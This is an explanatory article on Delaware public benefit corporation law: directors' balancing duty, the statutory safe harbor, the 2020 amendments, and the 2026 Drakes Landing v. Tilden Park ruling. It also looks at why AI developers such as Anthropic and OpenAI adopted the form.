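# Public Benefit Corporation Charters and the Open-Ended Missions of AI Developers

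## What is a public benefit corporation, and why do AI developers use the form?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with its stockholders' financial interests. Delaware created the form in 2013. Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence now use it: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and runs its business through OpenAI Group PBC. Both have very broad purposes. Anthropic's is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) benefits all of humanity.

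### Corporations, boards and Delaware

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and work for it. It can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners are its stockholders, whose shares give them a claim on the profits and usually a vote in electing the board of directors. The board makes the major decisions and hires executives to make the rest.

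Founders bring a corporation into being by filing a document with a state government. Delaware law calls this document the certificate of incorporation, and lawyers often just say "charter". It gives the company's name, its purpose and the kinds of stock it may issue. (The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is something else, a policy statement that happens to share the name.)

Founders can incorporate in any state, regardless of where the business will operate, and that state's law governs the relationship between stockholders and directors. The State of Delaware's *About Delaware's General Corporation Law* describes the statute as essentially a specialized contract law for those relationships. Rules on labor, pollution or competition come from other laws. In an example from the State of Delaware, a Delaware company with mines in ten other states must follow each of those states' mining laws, while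 Delaware law still determines what its directors owe its stockholders. Anthropic is similarly incorporated in Delaware but headquartered in San Francisco.

Delaware's Division of Corporations brings in about $2 billion a year for the state. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts 2.28 million entities registered there, most of them limited liability companies and about 426,000 of them corporations. They include more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and nearly 70% of US companies going public were also registered in Delaware. The report credits a flexible statute, a specialist business court called the Court of Chancery, experienced local lawyers and fast filing. The division has a financial interest in promoting the state, but its point about the court is hard to dispute. The court has written most of modern American corporate case law, so lawyers can usually predict how it will rule. Changing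 the statute also takes a supermajority of the legislature. Some companies and investors grew uneasy about Delaware around the start of 2025, but state officials have since said that the unease has eased, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), and the number of entities rose by about 130,000 in 2025.

### Whom directors serve

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty bars directors from using their position to benefit themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, though the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts usually find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. A certificate of incorporation can excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for breaching the duty of loyalty.

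The duties of loyalty and care don't specify what goal directors should pursue. The best-known answer comes from a Michigan lawsuit involving the Ford Motor Company. In 1916 Henry Ford held 58% of the company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge held 10%. The company had just earned nearly $60 million in a year and had about $54 million in cash and bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915. The Dodges sued after Ford stopped these dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and planned to double the factory and build an iron smelter. Ford said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible.

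In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another. The court would have allowed a hospital for the company's workers as an incidental expense, but not "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others".

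The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The court ordered a special dividend, but, as ProMarket notes, it reversed much of the lower court's judgment, and its decision does not bind courts in other states. Rhee (2023) calls the sentence about profit gratuitous. Ford's motives were also partly commercial. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for its new River Rouge plant.

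Delaware has its own modern version. In 2004 the online auction company eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and ran the site as a community service that was largely free to use. In January 2008, after eBay launched a competing site, they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that let the other stockholders buy new shares for almost nothing if eBay bought more stock or an outsider acquired 15%. In practice, eBay could no longer sell its stake as a single block. Newmark and Buckmaster said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might buy the company after their deaths.

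The Delaware Court of Chancery (2010) struck the pill down. The judge admired the wish to serve communities but held that a for-profit corporation with outside investors was the wrong vehicle for it. Its directors have to promote the company's value for its stockholders, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". The judge also found that the defendants had used the company's culture as a pretext and really wanted to punish eBay for competing. Those findings would have hurt the defendants under any legal theory, but the principle about directors' duties did not depend on them.

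Delaware judges still hold this view. In a 2025 speech, Lori Will, a vice chancellor of the same court, said that the interests of employees, customers or the environment "can be a means, but not an end" (Will (2026), in *Back to Basics*).

### What an ordinary board can already do for others

The business judgment rule gives ordinary directors far more freedom than those rulings alone suggest. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a stockholder rebuts that presumption, the court upholds the directors' decision if it has any rational business purpose, even if it turns out badly. Will defends the rule on the grounds that judges are not businesspeople, and that directors would stop taking risks if they feared a lawsuit over every decision that failed.

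Both famous cases show courts applying the rule. The Michigan court made Ford pay a dividend but declined to stop the expansion, remarking that "the judges are not business experts" and that a company must often plan for a distant future. It also let the price cut stand, although it had calculated that this would cost the company at least $48 million in a year.

The craigslist ruling shows this more clearly, because the same two men took several steps on one day and the court reviewed them by different standards. The poison pill failed under enhanced scrutiny, a stricter review of whether directors acted reasonably that applies to takeover defenses as well as to sales of control. The two men had also staggered the board elections, so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director. The court upheld that step under the business judgment rule, because it is rational for a business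 to keep a competitor out of confidential board meetings. A third measure, a share issue that diluted eBay, failed a still stricter test, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The ruling did not require craigslist to start charging for its listings.

The court listed ways a board may benefit others without a judge second-guessing it, such as giving to charity, paying staff more than it must, and promoting a particular corporate culture. The directors need only rationally believe that stockholders will eventually gain. On this basis, the board of an AI company that is an ordinary corporation could hold back a risky model, reasoning that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

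The board of a conventional corporation could not safely admit that a decision would hurt stockholders in both the short and long run, and then make it anyway for the public's sake. It is debatable how often a board would face this choice, since a competent lawyer can easily connect good behavior to long-run value. Still, the benefit corporation was meant to allow such decisions.

### The benefit corporation and the B Corp label

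The idea came from B Lab, an American nonprofit founded in 2006 to promote socially responsible business. Its supporters worried that a company's social mission would not outlast its founders, because new investors or a buyer could insist on returns and the law would support them. B Lab campaigned for a new kind of corporation whose directors would have to consider other interests as well as investors' returns. Maryland passed the first such statute in 2010, and other states followed.

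Delaware's version came three years later. Most benefit corporation laws give every company the same general purpose of having a material positive impact on society and the environment. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* instead requires each company to name at least one "specific" public benefit in its certificate. Directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. In other respects a PBC is a normal corporation. It can issue stock, pay dividends and list on an exchange, and it gets no tax exemption.

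The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on one or more categories of persons, entities, communities or interests. The definition doesn't limit how large a category can be, so it covers a literacy program in one town and seems to cover a benefit to all of humanity too. Anthropic's "specific" benefit is therefore about as general as the standard purpose that Delaware chose not to adopt.

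People often confuse public benefit corporations with "B Corps". B Corp status is a private certification that B Lab grants to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. aspadari, in *Bcorps B Boomin*, likens it to a Fair Trade label for a whole company. A certified company need not be a benefit corporation in law, and a Delaware PBC does not need this or any other outside certification. A company that loses its certification can no longer use the logo, but its directors' duties stay the same because its legal form determines what they owe and to whom.

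### Which AI developers chose it, and what they said

Anthropic has been a Delaware PBC since 2021. Its first certificate committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who read copies that a researcher had obtained from the state. Later versions replaced that phrase with one about the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, briefly explains the choice of a PBC, calling it "a structure consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

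OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders thought that form would keep the work free of profit incentives. It later added a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and in December 2024 it proposed turning that subsidiary into a PBC. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports that OpenAI's leadership called the change necessary to secure more investment. Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025) also describes a plan to raise capital for costly competition with companies such as Google. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

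Elon Musk's xAI was also a benefit corporation, under Nevada law, from April 2023 until it dropped the status in May 2024. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI's stated aim was a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, which is the standard wording of benefit corporation laws and does not mention AI. aspadari's blog names Inflection AI as another PBC, but the evidence is weaker than for the other three.

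Most other AI developers have not adopted the public benefit corporation form. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business all operate within ordinary for-profit companies. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, found only 4 nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 American generative AI startups.

Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article, trace the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to worries about AI safety. That explanation fits Anthropic's choice of the PBC form better than OpenAI's. The form is loose enough that the two companies could use it for different purposes. Anthropic took on a duty that an ordinary company would not have had. For OpenAI, the PBC was the more commercial option, because it could give investors something closer to normal stock than the capped arrangement had.

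Investors may also be unsure how to value PBC status. When Anthropic first filed to go public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this status could lead some investors to mark down the stock, which would make sense only if they expected the company's public purpose to cost them money at some point. Will's speech gives a reason to think it might not. Will argued that a board is accountable to no one if it can justify any decision by pointing to competing interests. Will was defending the rule for ordinary corporations, but the worry applies even more strongly to a duty to humanity, since directors could cite humanity's long-term benefit to justify either releasing a powerful model early or holding it back.

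The PBC form clearly permits directors to put the public ahead of profit in some decisions, but it is much less clear that a purpose this broad ever forces them to decide differently than they would have without it.

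## What does Delaware law require the directors of a public benefit corporation to do?

Delaware law requires the directors of a PBC to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. The company must also report to stockholders on that purpose at least every two years. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, and it protects directors who decide with care and without a conflict of interest, whatever balance they choose.

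The rules for public benefit corporations are in sections 361 to 368 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code. They add to the general corporation law and override it only where the two differ.

### Naming a purpose

Under section 362, a company's certificate of incorporation must identify it as a PBC in the heading and name at least one specific public benefit in the statement of purpose. Almost any type of benefit qualifies, and the statute's open-ended list of examples includes artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. The statute excludes only benefits to stockholders as stockholders, so a company can't name a higher share price as its public benefit.

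Section 362 doesn't define "specific" or provide a procedure for rejecting a purpose that is too vague. The usual advice comes from *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander, 2016). Alexander, a Delaware lawyer who helped draft the statute and later joined B Lab, recommends a purpose narrower than a general promise to do good, but broad enough that the company won't have to keep amending it. For instance, a company that feeds schoolchildren should commit itself to providing them with nutritious meals, without specifying its current method of doing so.

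Anthropic's purpose should rarely need amending because it is broad in everything except the activity it covers, developing and maintaining advanced AI.

### Balancing three interests

Section 365(a) contains the central duty. The board must manage the company "in a manner that balances" three interests:

- the pecuniary (financial) interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, such as employees, creditors, customers and suppliers;
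- the specific public benefit named in the certificate.

All three count as ends in themselves.

The statute does not rank the interests that directors must balance or give a formula for weighing them. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) point out in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* that the stated purpose does not take priority over the other interests. Profit does not take priority either. Section 365(a) does not prohibit a board from letting the purpose decide only close calls, or from giving up a large share of its profits for that purpose.

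Some lawyers have asked whether "balance" at least requires directors to give every interest some weight, since other states' laws only require directors to "consider" those interests. Alexander thinks it probably does, but says this may make little practical difference because the statute protects directors' balancing decisions so strongly.

Alexander suggests treating the duty as three goals: a competitive return for stockholders, a net positive effect on society and the environment, and a net positive effect on the particular benefit in the certificate. On this account, the drafters seem to have worried that the second goal was too broad to hold anyone to. A specific purpose was meant to be harder for directors to avoid, because a company that promises school meals, for example, plainly fails if it serves none.

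That reasoning holds only if the purpose is narrow. When the purpose is the good of humanity, its beneficiaries include nearly everyone the company could materially affect, so the second and third interests largely merge. Directors then weigh stockholders' interests against nearly everyone else's, which is close to the vague standard that the specific purpose was meant to make more precise.

### The safe harbor

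Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. It first provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated purpose or because the company's conduct affects their interests. Someone harmed by an AI product may have a claim under other laws, but can't sue the directors for breaching a fiduciary duty to humanity. Only stockholders who meet the ownership threshold in section 367 can sue over the balancing requirement.

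The second limit is the safe harbor. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, the law treats directors as having satisfied their fiduciary duties if the decision meets three conditions.

The director must have been informed. The statute doesn't define "informed", but Delaware's general rule is that directors should gather all the material information reasonably available to them before they decide. For a PBC, that includes information about its purpose and the people it affects, as well as financial forecasts.

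The director must also have been disinterested. Directors are interested when they have a personal financial stake in the outcome that stockholders generally don't share, as when a director sells a building to the company.

Finally, the decision must not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This condition is very easy to meet. Alexander traces the phrase to the Delaware Supreme Court's description of an irrational decision, which marks the outer limit of the business judgment rule. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, the Delaware judge Cook (2026) has since equated the condition with waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up.

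The safe harbor writes the business judgment rule into the statute and applies it to a wider set of goals. Before the law passed, this sort of breadth worried the Delaware bar committee that considered B Lab's proposal. Alexander, who chaired the committee, recalls that its first reaction was "far from positive". Members feared that the new form would give boards too much discretion, and that managers would use it to fend off hostile takeovers. The statute they eventually drafted kept that discretion but made the form voluntary and left enforcement to stockholders.

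According to Alexander, a board would break the rule if it stopped pursuing one of the three interests altogether, pursued one so feebly as to show conscious disregard, or made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo repeat this analysis almost word for word, but they work at Alexander's former firm, so their opinion is hardly independent. On this reading, the law forbids directors to abandon the purpose but doesn't require them to put it first in any particular decision.

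Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, was more hopeful about the form. He argued that benefit corporation laws could change the system that holds managers accountable, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Making It Easier for Directors To “Do The Right Thing”* (2014). That may be right, but stockholders who care about the purpose would have to apply the pressure, because the safe harbor leaves judges little room to do so.

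### When directors could owe money

A decision outside the safe harbor is not automatically a breach of duty, because a court would still have to review what the directors did. Even if the court finds a breach, the directors may not owe damages, because many certificates contain an exculpation clause, which section 102(b)(7) of the general corporation law permits. The clause frees directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law.

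This created a problem for PBCs. If directors knew they were supposed to balance three interests and made no attempt to do so, a court might well find bad faith, and an exculpation clause would then not protect them.

Section 365(c) removes most of the risk. If the directors had no conflict of interest, their failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies the exculpation clause. The same rule applies under section 145, which governs when a company may cover its directors' legal costs and liabilities. Stockholders who prove such a failure would generally have to ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, because they could not collect damages. (The wording may leave a small gap. Section 365(c) mentions bad faith and disloyalty but not knowing violations of law, and a board that openly refused to balance might be committing one.)

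Exculpation protects directors less than the safe harbor does. A director inside the safe harbor has satisfied the duty, so there is no breach for a court to correct. Cook adds that outsiders therefore can't be liable for aiding one. Exculpation removes only liability for damages, so there is still a breach, and a court could still issue an injunction.

Under Section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary company. Without this rule, a stockholder could argue that any director with a large holding is personally interested whenever profit competes with the company's public purpose. At AI developers, where a founder's shares can be worth billions of dollars, a director with a holding that large can vote for the more profitable option and still count as disinterested.

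A failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so founders can adopt a stricter rule by writing a clause that makes it count. Directors would then face personal liability for ignoring the purpose. Companies have a reason to avoid such a clause, since good candidates may refuse to join a board on those terms.

### The biennial statement

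Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated purpose and the best interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

The board chooses the objectives in this statement and the standards for measuring progress, and it also assesses the results. It could therefore choose objectives that the company was going to meet anyway. Delaware law requires the company to give the statement only to its stockholders, so the people the purpose is supposed to benefit may never see it.

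Still, directors must write down in the statement what they think the purpose requires, and stockholders can later compare that with what the company did. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns PBCs not to treat the statement as marketing, because it is a legal obligation and a chance for the board to show that it is doing its job.

Section 366(c) permits, but does not require, the certificate or bylaws to make the company report more often, publish the statement, use a third-party standard, or obtain third-party certification. Alexander offers a sample clause that requires an annual statement on the company's website, prepared under an outside standard. The organization that sets the standard must be independent of the company and must disclose its criteria, how it weights them, and who funds it.

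### The 2020 amendments and the vote to leave

Delaware has loosened the statute twice since 2013. Under the original version, an existing corporation could become a PBC only with the approval of 90% of every class of its stock, including classes that normally had no vote. Legislators worried that hardly any company could meet that threshold, and in 2015 they lowered it to two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. A PBC needed the same two-thirds vote to leave the form or change its stated purpose. The 2015 changes also let PBCs drop the label from their names, although their stock certificates must still carry it.

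The larger revision came with the Delaware General Assembly's *DE HB341*, which the governor signed on July 16, 2020, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). It made four main changes:

- It repealed the two-thirds votes, both for joining and for leaving.
- It ended appraisal rights for stockholders whose company becomes a PBC. These rights had let dissenting stockholders in some companies, mostly unlisted ones, demand a court-determined fair price for their shares.
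- It rewrote section 365(c). Previously a company had to put the protection against findings of bad faith in its certificate. Now the protection is automatic, and a company must write a clause to remove it. The rule on directors' stockholdings is also from 2020.
- It clarified that the ownership threshold in section 367 applies to every type of lawsuit over balancing.

With the special votes gone, the ordinary rule for amending a certificate applies. The board and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must approve a change, including one that drops PBC status or rewrites the stated purpose. A merger that turns PBC shares into shares of a conventional company no longer requires a two-thirds vote either.

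The low threshold makes the form easier to try, which was the point of the reform, but it also makes the purpose less durable. B Lab's supporters had wanted a mission that new investors could not simply remove. Under the present rule, investors can remove it if they acquire most of the votes and the board is willing. The directors would still be running a PBC when they proposed the change, so the balancing requirement presumably applies to their proposal, but the safe harbor presumably does too.

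According to JD Supra, the majority rule applies unless the certificate provides otherwise, so founders who want stronger protection can restore the two-thirds vote or set a higher one. They could also give a particular class of stock a veto.

The PBC sections have not changed since 2020. The legislature amended the general corporation law again in July 2026, but Richards Layton's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes changes to only three sections, all outside the PBC rules.

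### The model law in other states

Most other states with benefit corporations follow the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which B Lab commissioned. By 2016, 29 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some version of it. The model law gives directors a vaguer purpose than Delaware law does but exposes them to more outside scrutiny.

| | Delaware | Model legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit | A general benefit to society and the environment, with specific ones optional |
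| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider the interests of all stakeholders |
| Report | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to the public |
| Third-party standard | Optional | Required |
| Special benefit director or officer | Optional | Required in some states |

Illinois law, which uses the model wording, requires companies to assess their impact on society and the environment "taken as a whole", against a third-party standard. A company can't do well on this measure by pointing to one good program while the rest of its business does harm.

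Lawsuits under the model also differ from those in Delaware. The model's enforcement section, reproduced in Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model*, allows complaints only through a special "benefit enforcement proceeding" and bars money damages against the company. A plaintiff can claim that the company failed to "pursue or create" a public benefit, and so can challenge its results. In Delaware, Alexander notes, courts can't reject a balancing decision on its merits if the directors acted in good faith.

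For a company that sells clothes or coffee, the model law is probably stricter than Delaware's. It's less clear that it would constrain an AI developer much, because third-party standards generally measure social and environmental performance, and a good score on wages or emissions is weak evidence that a new AI model is safe to release.

### A worked example: launch or delay

Suppose a Delaware PBC exists to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and has just finished a new model. Launching now should earn $500 million in profit over the next year. The company's safety team wants six more months to study whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor plans to release a similar product in the spring, so the delay would probably cost the company $300 million it could never recover.

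Alexander's checklist for PBC boards gives the directors a sensible way to proceed. They identify who would be affected, including customers, employees and the public. They ask management and the safety team how each option would affect those groups and stockholders, and they bring in an outside biosecurity expert. They then acknowledge that they can't satisfy everyone, make a decision they believe is reasonable, and record the trade-off in the minutes. Morrison Foerster also recommends recording all three interests, partly because stockholders can often obtain board minutes before they sue.

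In the first case, the board votes to launch. Its minutes record that the expert thought the danger was small, that doctors and scientists would benefit from the model, and that the profits would pay for more safety research. The safe harbor covers the directors even if every member of the safety team disagreed. They were informed, a sensible person could approve the decision, and although several of them own a lot of stock, that doesn't make them interested.

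Suppose instead that the same board, with the same information, votes to wait. The directors admit in the minutes that stockholders will lose about $300 million and will probably never recover it, but conclude that even a small chance of a catastrophe outweighs the money. The safe harbor covers this decision too, because the directors were just as informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could approve it. An ordinary corporation's board could not safely have admitted in its minutes that stockholders would probably never recover such a loss.

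The outcome changes only if the facts about the board change. A director who has been promised a $10 million bonus for launching by January has a conflict and loses the protection. If the board approves the launch in ten minutes without reading the safety team's memo, a stockholder can argue that it wasn't informed. If the directors resolve that safety will no longer affect any launch decision, they have arguably stopped balancing. A board that delayed every product indefinitely, with no plan ever to earn a return, would have the opposite problem of abandoning its stockholders.

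## How has a Delaware court judged directors under this duty?

On July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on PBC directors' duties in a sale of control. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook concluded that directors who sell control of a PBC don't have to get the highest price for its stockholders. The court dismissed the case under the safe harbor without establishing whether the directors had balanced competing interests, because the stockholders hadn't alleged in their complaint that the directors failed to do so.

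### MPower's rescue financing

MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that lends money to international students to attend college in the United States. It borrows the money from banks and other lenders, and has issued more than $600 million in loans. By late 2024 it seemed to be nearing profitability. But its agreements with those lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling stock at more than $20 a share.

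MPower already owed nearly $109 million to two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, which also owned 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had picked two of the nine directors. The funds first offered to lend MPower $15 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into stock. Full conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company and cut everyone else's stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

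The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the $15.50 at which investors had valued the stock in July 2021. A price that old is weak evidence of what the shares were worth in 2025, but the gap helps explain why the other stockholders objected.

The board approved the terms on January 31 while keeping the right to look for a better deal. Tilden Park's two designees did not vote. The board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to seek the same amount of money with much less dilution. It opened the company's data to other potential investors on March 6 and gave them until March 15 to make offers. The stockholders later complained that the adviser had not approached obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and had turned away existing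 stockholders who offered $20 million.

People inside the company disagreed about whether to hold a stockholder vote. MPower's lawyer recommended one and the chief executive agreed. Phillip Riese, who later sat on the committee, had also said that any dilutive deal should require stockholder approval. One of Tilden Park's designees objected. In mid-March, two groups that together owned more than half the stock wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a vote.

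The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. According to Morrison Foerster, the stockholders never alleged that MPower's governing documents expressly required one. Under the final agreements, the funds would lend about $28 million and choose seven directors, a majority of the board. They also gained a veto over new stock, new debt, mergers, changes to the corporate documents, and the hiring and firing of managers.

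Holders of nearly 30% of the common stock sued in August 2025 to block borrowing reported as "highly dilutive" (Montgomery, 2025, *Student Loan Co. Sued In Chancery Over 'Unfair' Lender Deal*). They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties and the funds of aiding the breach. The court declined to speed up the case, and at the hearing in April 2026 the stockholders dropped their separate claim for an injunction.

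### The duty to get the best price

The stockholders relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the takeover of the cosmetics company. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must try to get the best value reasonably available for its stockholders. They can't choose a lower bid in order to get better treatment for employees. Courts also apply enhanced scrutiny to these sales, since directors may favor a particular buyer out of greed or another personal motive. Both sides seemed to accept that the doctrine would have covered MPower's financing if MPower had been an ordinary corporation.

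Lawyers use "Revlon" to mean both a standard of conduct, which is what directors must do (here, get the best price), and a standard of review, which is how closely a court examines what they did. Cook separated the two. The Delaware Supreme Court has been unclear about which one it created. In 2001 it said that *Revlon* creates no new type of fiduciary duty, but in 2009 it described "only one *Revlon* duty", to get stockholders the best price.

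Cook concluded that *Revlon* can't be a standard of conduct for PBC directors. Directors who must concentrate on price can't also balance it against two other interests, as section 365(a) requires. Even the stockholders conceded that the court would have to modify the doctrine for a PBC. The opinion cites a 2014 article in which Leo Strine drew the same conclusion from the statute.

Suppose a PBC that runs free clinics receives two offers. One buyer would pay $100 a share and close the clinics, and the other would pay $90 and keep them open. An ordinary board selling control would have to take the $100, assuming both buyers could pay. A PBC's board could take the $90, though the ruling doesn't require it to. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call this freedom a "sweet pill", after the poison pill, because it lets directors refuse a high bidder who won't support the mission.

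The complaint did not allege that MPower's committee had refused a better offer for the students' sake, so the court did not have to decide how much money directors may give up for a public benefit.

Law firms also disagree about whether this part of the opinion is binding. Several describe it as a holding, but Morrison Foerster says the court did not rely on it and later courts don't have to follow it. Morrison Foerster seems right, since the stockholders would have lost under the safe harbor anyway. But the conclusion follows so directly from the wording of section 365(a) that another judge would probably agree.

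### Enhanced scrutiny for PBCs

Cook left open whether *Revlon* could still apply to PBCs as a standard of review. Directors selling a company with a public purpose still face the temptations that come with a sale, so a court might ask whether their balancing fell outside "the range of reasonableness", a test the opinion calls "PBC enhanced scrutiny".

This test would be harder for directors to pass than the safe harbor's, which asks only whether any person of sound judgment could approve the decision. In the clinic example, a judge could ask whether the directors had tried to persuade the higher bidder to keep the clinics open, or whether they preferred the lower bidder because it had promised to keep them on the board.

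In a 2014 article that Cook also cites, Frederick Alexander and his coauthors suggested a narrower test. Under it, a court might check that directors acted reasonably to get the most total value from a sale, but largely let them decide how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. The test in the opinion would cover the division too.

Even if courts adopt PBC enhanced scrutiny, it may not decide many cases. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, point out that the safe harbor could still defeat a lawsuit under the stricter standard. The standard would then matter mainly for conflicted or poorly informed boards.

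### Applying the safe harbor

The stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed at least one of the safe harbor's conditions. They didn't need proof yet, because a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true.

They gave up the first condition by conceding that all three committee members were disinterested.

The next condition was that the committee be informed. The statute doesn't specify how careless directors must be to fail this condition, and Delaware courts use different tests in different settings. Under the business judgment rule, a plaintiff must show gross negligence, which is close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, directors fail if their efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable. Cook did not decide which test applies when a PBC sells control, because the stockholders failed both. They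 had conceded that they could not show gross negligence, and their complaint attacked only the search for a better deal, which concerns stockholders' finances and not the other two interests.

The argument for the stricter test depends on the sale of control. When an AI developer's board decides whether to release a model, control of the company does not change hands, so a plaintiff would presumably have to show gross negligence.

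Under the opinion, a plaintiff must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Glover and Korn take this to mean a failure on all three. Morrison Foerster notes that a director could then win by showing that he or she had considered any one of them. A literal reading would protect a board that studied the price carefully but never thought about its mission, although section 365(a) requires it to weigh both. The court probably didn't intend that, since the complaint didn't address two of the interests at all.

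Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) concludes, more modestly, that a complaint attacking only the price may not be enough. Even on that reading, stockholders who lose money in a careless sale may have to argue about the public benefit, whether or not they care about it.

The last condition depended on whether the deal was waste, and the stockholders didn't argue that it was. MPower got cash it urgently needed.

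The committee had therefore satisfied its duties, so the funds could not have aided a breach. Glover and Korn caution that this would not necessarily protect a lender or buyer from a claim about its own conduct. A controlling stockholder can owe duties to the other stockholders, and the court did not consider whether the funds had become controlling stockholders.

### Directors who never try to balance

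In their brief opposing dismissal, the stockholders argued for the first time that the committee had done no balancing, noting that nothing in the record showed any. Cook rejected the argument because a brief can't add allegations to a complaint and because the stockholders offered no specific facts to support it. They could have requested MPower's internal records before suing but had not. The lack of evidence therefore counted against them, and the directors did not have to show that they had balanced anything.

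A better-prepared plaintiff might get further. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests, but noted that section 365(c) normally lets an exculpation clause protect such directors if they have no conflict of interest.

Section 365(c) doesn't specify whose conflict counts. If it means the people who made the decision, MPower's committee was clearly protected. If it means the whole board, a plaintiff might point to Tilden Park's two designees, although under Delaware law a director isn't conflicted merely because a party to the deal chose them. The court didn't decide the question because the defendants hadn't raised section 365(c).

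Section 144 of the general corporation law gave the committee another defense. As amended in 2025, it protects many deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the committee on this ground too, and under MPower's exculpation clause.

Greco and Guarnera (2026) note in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that section 144 can also protect ordinary corporations in sales of control. MPower's PBC status therefore seems less decisive. An ordinary board with an equally independent committee might have won the same lawsuit, though it would still have had a duty to seek the best price.

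### The missing students

The investors who sued mainly objected that the deal would dilute their shares. According to Morrison Foerster, their complaint contained the words "public benefit" only once, to say what kind of company MPower was. They alleged nothing about the company's stated purpose or how the deal would affect students.

The court therefore never considered whether the financing was good for students, and the answer isn't obvious. Without the cash, MPower would have broken its loan agreements and might have had to stop lending. But the deal gave two investment funds a majority of the board and, once they converted their debt, most of the votes. Under Delaware's ordinary rule for amending a certificate, that control would be enough to remove the company's public purpose, unless MPower's certificate requires more.

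A stockholder suing over the mission would have had to allege different facts, for instance that the committee never asked whether the funds planned to keep lending to students from poorer countries.

### Other rulings on the balancing requirement

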